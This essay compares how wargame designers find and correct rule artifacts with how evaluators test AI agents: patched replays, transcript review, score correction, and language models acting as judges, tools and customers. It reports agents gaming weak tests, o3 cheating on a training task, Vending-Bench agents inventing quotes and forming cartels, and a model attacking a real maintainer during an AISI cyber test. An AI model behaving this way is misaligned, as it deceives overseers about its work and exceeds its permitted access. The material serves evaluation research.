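Designers can test some rules against real events. Between the world wars, the US Navy played games at the Naval War College and held large exercises at sea. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the college improved its rules using both live tests of how accurately aircraft hit their targets and figures for the fuel and supplies consumed in the exercises. The Navy in turn used the college's rules to improve the umpiring at sea. Such a test could have settled how many hits the rules should give level bombers against a moving carrier.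 Flying AI pilots in a real F-16 served a similar purpose, within safety limits.

Checking a game against history can introduce a fault if the history is wrong. Wargame Space's *Divebombers, Mr. Rico! Zillions of ’em!* (2014) describes how Fuchida's story about aircraft on deck entered the rules of hobby games. In C.V., a board game about Midway, bombs do double damage to a carrier with aircraft on its deck, while torpedoes do double damage to one with aircraft being armed in its hangar. A player who expects dive bombers therefore learns that armed aircraft are safer in the hangar. In the real battle, the bombs went through the wooden decks and started fires among the aircraft in the hangars. The designer introduced this fault by comparing the game with inaccurate history.

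Live exercises have artifacts of their own. *Wargaming Types and Methods* (Mouat, 2025) describes a class of training system that combines real troops and equipment with simulated effects. The best-known examples use lasers. When a soldier fires a blank, a laser on the rifle sends out a beam, and sensors on the opponent's clothing register a hit. Leaves can stop the beam but not a bullet, so a bush that would only hide a soldier in war also protects him in the exercise.

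Troops can wrongly conclude from this that hedges give good cover and that firing into them is pointless. Neither mistake looks like cheating, because soldiers should hide in hedges anyway. The exercise rewards the right action for a partly wrong reason, which matters only in real combat. An umpire who walks with the troops can correct the mistake by declaring casualties behind the hedge. Instructors can also tell soldiers how the laser differs from a bullet, though a warning may have less effect than weeks of practice in which hiding behind a hedge worked.

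### Approving a model for a stated use

Armed forces check computer models through a formal procedure called verification, validation and accreditation. Verification means checking whether the program does what its designers specified. Validation means assessing how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is acceptable for that use.

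Verification alone would not have caught the fault in RSAS, because the program correctly applied the figure its designers had given it for night attacks. The figure may have been valid when they chose it and become wrong when the aircraft changed, so a validation can go out of date even if the program stays the same.

The use a model is approved for matters just as much. OpSim may deserve approval for comparing officers' plans, but that approval should not extend to training a learning agent. If Kernan was right about the naval model used in 2002, the staff would have known from an approval limited to the open sea that they needed to check the model again before adding civilian traffic.

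The procedure has a weakness when players or agents look for exploits, because the person who approves a model has to foresee how people will use it, and an exploit is a use that nobody foresaw. A sensible approval would therefore state who or what will make the decisions, and would lapse if that changed.

The term "validate" can also mislead. In the UK Ministry of Defence's wargaming process, it names the step of checking whether the event met its objectives and whether those were the right ones, so a game can pass even if its combat model is badly wrong.

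### The dispute over computer adjudication

Some military analysts want computers to take over more of the umpire's work, arguing that models based on data give more valid results than a panel of officers with dice. The handbook of the French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE, recommends simulations with rigid rules, realistic data and no arbitration for games that test a concept. The case for this is strong in some respects, because a program applies the same rule to both sides regardless of an admiral's rank and can run the same battle a thousand times with one number changed.

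*Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) argues that a model of a future war depends on guesses about untested weapons and enemy behaviour, that these guesses are buried in the code, and that people trust detailed output too readily. Players may also try to "beat the machine" instead of fighting the opponent. All three writers work in the war gaming department of the US Naval War College, which critics had accused of falling behind. Their concern about players fairly describes what Lenat did in Traveller, although the game's rules were on paper and Eurisko only searched them.

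Their weakest claim is that a human umpire's reasoning is transparent. Rubel, from the same college, describes umpires who are too short of time to explain their rulings to players, and who may not know exactly why they ruled as they did. Others can challenge a person's judgement only if that person explains it. Code is hard to read, but the staff could at least find the 25% in RSAS and change it. If an umpire had believed that aircraft were useless at night, the staff would have had no code to inspect for that assumption.

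The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Compton and colleagues would let models calculate which sensors can detect which ships, since that is mostly physics. They would also run likely engagements in advance to give umpires a range of results to draw on. This modern form of mixed adjudication suits games meant to study decisions. For estimating losses, repeated runs of a model are better, provided someone has validated the model for the conditions being simulated. NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends alternating between games and models, using the game to choose what to model and the model's results as input to the next game.

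Compton and colleagues offer no measurements to support their view. Researchers could compare umpires and a computer directly by having each decide the results of the same exercise, with weapons whose performance had already been established in live trials. Whichever came closer to the trial results would have the better claim to rigour, at least for that kind of battle.

### What a game can support

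A single game can show that an event is plausible, but not how likely it is. In 1902–03, two captains at the Russian naval academy played out a war with Japan. The report concluded that Japan's best opening would be a surprise attack on the Russian fleet at anchor, which is how the war began in 1904. The danger deserved a response, but Admiral Rozhestvensky, who umpired the game, seems to have ignored the report. The warning would have been just as useful if Japan had never attacked.

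Claims of success need more caution than claims of failure. Weuve and colleagues treat "the game validated the concept" as a sign of bad analysis. In 2015, with the 2002 exercise in mind, Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge similarly advised in War on the Rocks that one game never validates anything, although a series may discredit a really bad idea. The difference makes sense because a plan has to survive every good reply an opponent could find. But a defeat discredits a plan only if the winning move would work outside the game.

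A wargame's result is more reliable if it holds when players repeat the game with different assumptions. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of FMC, an American maker of armoured vehicles, which used a wargame to assess a merger with part of General Dynamics. The result pointed to a merger with another company instead. FMC's chief disliked this and had his staff replay the game several times with different assumptions, but the result did not change. He accepted it and asked why nobody had told him his idea was so bad, and an employee said it was because the idea was his.

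There is very little measured evidence that any of these practices work. Weuve and colleagues built their list from games they remembered going wrong and from Perla's theory of design, and they call their method "not, strictly speaking, scientific". The handbooks rely on experience and success stories. Admiral Chester Nimitz told the Naval War College in 1950 that players in its games had foreseen everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. He was speaking as the college's guest, and nobody counted the events players had predicted that never happened.

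The UK handbook cites one study, by Kesten Green (2005), which found that role play predicted people's decisions in conflicts better than experts or game theory did. This is evidence for putting people in opposing roles, but not that playtests find exploits or that written reasons make umpires fairer.

A fairly small experiment could measure how much testers' instructions affect the number of faults they find. A designer could plant ten known faults in a set of rules and give copies to two groups, asking one to check that the game runs and the other to win by any legal means. In a similar test, umpires could rule on identical battles with the sides swapped, both with and without having to write down their reasons. Nobody seems to have published either experiment.

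## Which of these methods work for testing AI agents

An AI agent can play the same game 200 times in a day, usually without remembering the earlier games, and its software can record every step. Several wargaming methods therefore work better on agents than on military officers, but others depend on a small number of honest players who can say what they were thinking.

The table compares how people found and corrected the faults in the eight cases.

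| Case | Artifact | Strategy | Who noticed, and how | Correction | Did anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | No lasting cost for lost ships; cheap armour | Mass of armoured ships, plus one that was almost unhittable | Lenat, from simulated battles; the organisers, when he won | New rules for 1982, including a ban on repairs | Only in the next tournament, which Lenat also won |
| Millennium Challenge | Disputed: ships too close to shore, defences off or unable to hit some missiles | Massed missile strike | Exercise staff, after the attack | An expert's recount without air-launched hits | One fault, on paper |
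| AlphaDogfight | Exact positions, no 500-foot limit, no danger from debris | Head-on gun attack | DARPA's manager and pilots, watching the fights | Safety rules and new weapons in later training | The safety rules, in a real F-16; not the close attack |
| Army ground combat | Tanks could cross impassable ground | Driving straight across | Researchers, watching the trained agent | None described | No |
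| Nuclear crises | Territory for escalating, no cost for deaths | Nuclear threats and strikes | Researchers, by varying the game or recounting moves | None in Payne's game | Only in related games |
| Vending-Bench | Few penalties for dishonesty | Invented quotes, cartels, unpaid refunds | Andon Labs, reading the runs | None for the missing penalties | No |
| Coding agents | Weak tests, published fixes within reach | Gaming the tests, copying fixes | Benchmark users, CAISI and Cursor, searching logs | Later history removed, web blocked, tests protected | Yes, on the same tasks |
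| AISI's July 2026 test | Open internet, faulty instructions | Attack on a real maintainer, which earned no score | AISI's security staff, from unusual data transfers | Internet access no longer standard, more monitoring | Replays tested clearer facts, not the new security |

People discovered most of the strategies only after a player or an agent had used them. They removed the fault, ran the same tasks again and published both scores only for coding agents. Payne's game, Vending-Bench and the Army's simulators also run without live troops, so cost doesn't explain why nobody did the same for them.

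### Finding faults before the test

Listing what a simulator fails to model also works for testing AI agents, but the designer should add the actions that the simulator fails to penalise. With such a list for Vending-Bench, readers would know not to treat the score as a forecast of profit.

Hostile playtesting can find faults that nobody thought to list, and it works better with AI agents than in wargames because a designer can order agents to cheat on every task. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, used such trials during construction. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), one language model writes wrong solutions that pass a task's tests, and another writes new tests to catch them. With one attempt per task, the first model succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 from DeepSWE and 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench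 4.1. SWE-Bench Pro V2 had already been repaired. More attempts would presumably have succeeded on more tasks, so a low count is weak evidence that a benchmark is sound.

An attack shows what agents could do, which may differ greatly from what they have done. On DeepSWE, the attacker succeeded on 8% of the tasks, but a review of 1,344 passes on the public leaderboard found 12 wrong ones, less than 1%. A designer should still repair a serious flaw before anyone exploits it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes one in SWE-bench, whose scorer accepted test results from an environment that the agent's code could alter. A submission could pass almost every task that way without fixing any bugs.

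Approval for a stated use also works for testing AI agents, provided the approval expires with each new model. Anthropic notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time of the July incident. Under such a rule, someone would have had to reconsider that access before testing Mythos 5.

### Reading the full record

A pass rate leaves out most of what happened in a run. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, that found refusals and faulty tools. Both can make an agent look less able than it is, so reading transcripts can correct scores that are too low as well as scores that are too high.

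Reviewers need a rule for what counts as an exploit. *OWE-Bench* counts an attempt only if the agent acted on it and the commands themselves show the purpose, such as searching private files for answers. The model's stated reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because models reveal very different amounts of it and those that reveal more would look more dishonest. Language models read every run, and people check each finding by hand. *OWE-Bench* also reports eleven borderline cases without counting them. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing computer failures, also separates attempts from exploits that earned a pass. A failed attempt doesn't inflate the score, but it is still evidence of how the agent behaves.

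Ordinary logs may not show whether an exploit affected the score. *BenchShield* reports exploits in 314 of 456 runs, but the existing records were enough to determine this for almost none of the attempts. Evaluators therefore have to record what the scorer read and ran, as well as what the agent did.

A search of test records can miss incidents if it leaves out some of the relevant records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had overlooked another group of records, one of which contained a fourth incident. Its later search of about 481 million records began with an automatic scan for signs such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review.

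In independent re-adjudication, a second group decides the result from the same evidence. The retired naval officer did this in 2002. It is easier with agents because reviewers can copy the whole record. AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of Mythos 5's attack, and AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for a third analysis. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the first two groups discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between reviewers who had never spoken.

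### Patched replay, step by step

A record may show that an agent used an exploit, but not whether it would have succeeded otherwise. A patched replay can answer that.

1. Save the exact model, prompt, tools and software. Write down which feature is under suspicion and what should change without it.
2. Remove that feature and nothing else.
3. Check the patch. Known correct solutions must still pass, and the known exploit must fail.
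4. Run the old and new versions many times each, since two single runs can differ by chance. An agent that learned the exploit in training also needs retraining.
5. Compare exploits, passes and other behaviour, then read some of the patched runs for new exploits.

Thaman reports that protecting the scorer, restricting file access and making similar changes cut exploits from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. Task success stayed at about 83%, so the changes did not make the tasks noticeably harder for an agent working honestly.

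A careless patch can create a new artifact, most often by rejecting correct work. *Auditing Reward Hackability* guards against this by first running each new test on the official solution. This check removed three of the 14 tasks that had first looked exploitable. One correct solution is not enough, so *FrontierCode* also tries a second, different one.

A patch can also reveal to an agent that it is being tested. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, OpenAI's o3 had to speed up a training script and could cheat by copying a finished model. It exploited the task in all ten runs, and clearer instructions that forbade copying did not help. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced that to three runs in ten, but it left the loophole open and revealed that someone was judging the model. The result therefore measures the effect of a threat,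 and o3 might behave differently in a job without one.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants exploits by putting the solution and the tests in a folder that the agent can find. Monitoring software records whether the agent opens them, so nobody has to interpret its intentions. This is close to the planted-fault experiment that wargamers do not seem to have run. But if a model infers that it is being tested, it may identify the folder as a trap, so the measured rate of exploitation may differ from the rate when answers leak by accident.

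### Correcting a score: an illustrative example

In this invented example, an agent passes 120 of 200 runs. Reviewers read all 120 passing runs and find that the agent used an exploit in 30 of them. The evaluator can treat those 30 runs in four ways.

| Treatment of the 30 runs | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 120 of 200, or 60% | How often does the agent satisfy this scorer? |
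| Count them as failures | 90 of 200, or 45% | How often did it do the task properly while the exploit was available? |
| Leave them out | 90 of 170, or 53% | How often did it succeed when it didn't pass by an exploit? |
| Rerun them with the fault removed, and 12 pass | 102 of 200, or 51% | How often would it succeed without the exploit? |

A company deciding whether to trust the agent's finished work should use the 45% figure, because a job may contain similar loopholes. A researcher comparing the abilities of two agents needs the 51% figure. The 53% figure estimates ability only if the 30 runs were on tasks of average difficulty. In this example those tasks were harder, since the agent passed 40% of them honestly and 53% of the rest. This is plausible because the models that Gui tested usually tried to solve the task honestly first.

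The corrected score of 51% is also uncertain. With only 30 reruns, the true pass rate on them could reasonably be anywhere from 25% to 58%, which would put the corrected score between about 49% and 54%. Rerunning only those 30 also assumes that the patch would have changed nothing in the other 170 runs. If possible, an evaluator should rerun all 200.

Reading every pass may take too long. Suppose reviewers instead read 40 passes chosen at random and find exploits in 10. The estimated rate is 25%, with a 95% Wilson interval (a standard range for a proportion estimated from a sample) of about 14% to 40%. Across all 120 passes, that is between 17 and 48 exploits. If exploits count as failures, the score is between 36% and 51%. The true range is slightly narrower because the sample covers a third of all the passes.

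These figures don't account for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers catch only 60% of exploits, the 30 they found imply about 50, and the estimated rate of genuine successes drops from 45% to 35%. That catch rate is realistic, judging by how much cheating the monitors missed in ImpossibleBench. The 80 failures need checking too, because the tests may have rejected some correct work.

### Umpires, good faith and debriefs

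A wargame may have several umpires for one battle, but an AI evaluation may have many runs for each human judge. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three people labelled each run of a computer-using agent, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Labelling 1,019 runs took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes a run. At that rate, one person could have judged AISI's 122 runs in about two and a half working weeks, but would have needed about 3,600 working years for Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged records. Human umpires can judge a sample and the hardest cases, and software has to judge the rest.

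Relying on players' good faith works even less well for AI agents. An officer who finds that tanks can cross a cliff in a wargame will often report it because he wants to learn about war, but a training algorithm reinforces the crossing if it scored well. Trained models differ in honesty, as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol did in Vending-Bench, so evaluators have to measure it in each model.

Debriefing officers works because they can usually say why they made a decision, even if they are sometimes wrong. A model will also generate explanations, but these may have little connection with what caused its behaviour, as the mismatch between answers and actions in AISI's replays suggests.

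When an agent stops and reports that a test is flawed, the report can still be useful if someone can check it. The Naval War College's staff did this with the air commanders' complaint about their results.

### Language models as judges

Evaluators now leave most of the judging to language models. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges on their 1,019 runs, in which agents operated websites, phones and desktop computers. Each judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, looked at the last five screenshots and decided whether the agent had completed the task. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the human verdict on 89.7% of runs. Across all the judges, wrong passes outnumbered wrong failures three to one.

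Leniency on this scale can badly inflate a score. GPT-4o accepted 96.8% of the successful runs but also 31% of the failed ones. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time, a judge with these acceptance rates would score it at 0.40 × 0.968 + 0.60 × 0.31, or about 57%. An evaluator who knows both rates can recover the true 40%, but only if the new runs resemble those used to measure the rates. On 284 hard cases, drawn mostly from runs that had divided the human annotators, GPT-4o caught only 17% of the failures. Opus 4.8 judged 69.7% of these cases correctly and recognised most of the successes, but marking every run as a failure would have been just as accurate, because about 70% of them were failures.

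Judges typically err by accepting an agent's claim that it has finished, which is another form of the problem with candid debriefs. When Sun and colleagues removed all the agent's text, the judges' accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, whereas changing the number of screenshots made little difference. They conclude that judges rely too much on the agent's own story. But removing only the reasoning and keeping the list of actions lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points. Much of the text was legitimate evidence of what the agent had typed and clicked.

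Adding judges helps little. A majority vote of the best three judges beat the best single judge by about one point, because the three tended to be wrong about the same runs.

Some judges are too strict. *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how agents investigate a break-in to a computer network, compared three judges with a security expert on 60 checkpoints. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the expert's, but were slightly harsher. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grading answers to legal questions rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepted 3% of the wrong ones. SecRespond's judges worked from a detailed rubric and the legal questions had official answers, which probably made a persuasive story less likely to affect the grade.

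However, a model given a rubric may still grade differently from people. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of an assistant for students, gave GPT-5.4 the human raters' rubric and three worked examples. GPT-5.4's average mark for correctness was 1.44 out of 2, compared with 1.24 from the human raters, and it agreed with them only slightly on individual answers.

An AI judge's reliability can depend as much on who wrote the work as on the rubric. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark on German law, GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test for replacing a human reviewer on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by language models. The comparison relied on one expert's marks, so it is not conclusive, but it is a good reason to approve a judge only for the kind of work on which someone has checked it.

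### Language models as tools and users

Language models also simulate the software an agent uses. A simulated tool has to respond to a command and keep track of what the command changed. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a tool's code, its current state and a command. The models got the resulting state right almost every time when the command should have changed nothing, but in only 10% to 23% of cases when it should have changed something.

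For four of the models, at least half of the failures on larger updates came with exactly the right reply, which hid the error. An agent could therefore read that a booking had gone through when the simulated database contained no booking, and a scorer that checks the database would fail the agent. The test is strict, because one wrong field makes the whole update count as a failure, and nobody could predict some fields, such as timestamps, without running the code. Even so, ordinary code should keep track of anything with a definite answer, as it does for most sales in Vending-Bench.

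In AISI's replays, a language model invented the result of every action. This is less of a problem when testing whether a model will attack than when giving it a score, but an implausible result can still make the model suspicious. Järviniemi and colleagues are working on more realistic simulations so that they can include models such as GPT-6 Astra in direct comparisons. To check realism, *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared 14 simulated office tools with 50 recorded calls to the real ones, half of which had failed, and recreated the real starting state each time. Simulated tools can also affect the judge. In *Gecko* (2026), a judge recognised 96.7% of successful runs with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, though it caught 87.5% of failures in both cases.

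Simulated customers have had more scrutiny. The agent that Zhou and colleagues tested succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with real people and on up to 77.8% with simulated ones. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and changed only the model playing the customer, and the average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. If two agents faced different simulated customers, a 15-point gap between their scores may therefore not reflect any difference between the agents.

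Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the customers followed their own instructions, and found that they did not in 24.4% of the successful runs. Most often the customers volunteered information before the agent asked for it. This barely changed the pass rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call. The check also depends on a language model, and it misses some failures. A separate program found 54 runs of the telephone-support tasks in which the customer had failed to take a required action, but 23 of those runs had met every criterion in the check.

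Tests with simulated customers can understate an agent's success rate as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted shopping tasks by how often an agent had passed them in five runs with a simulated customer. With Americans in place of the simulated customer, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed and only 39% of the time on tasks it had passed three times in five. Chance explains part of the first result, since an agent that can pass a task one time in five will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time. Chance explains the second result less easily, because it should move the success rate from 60% towards the average of 50%, not well below it. However, there were only three tasks at each level.

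Tests with simulated customers were also less accurate for some groups of speakers than for others. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

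Correcting a simulated customer is as risky as any other patch. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to reflect what they had learned about real people, then tested the revised version on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale, and it predicted the agent's success rate less accurately. They recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order.
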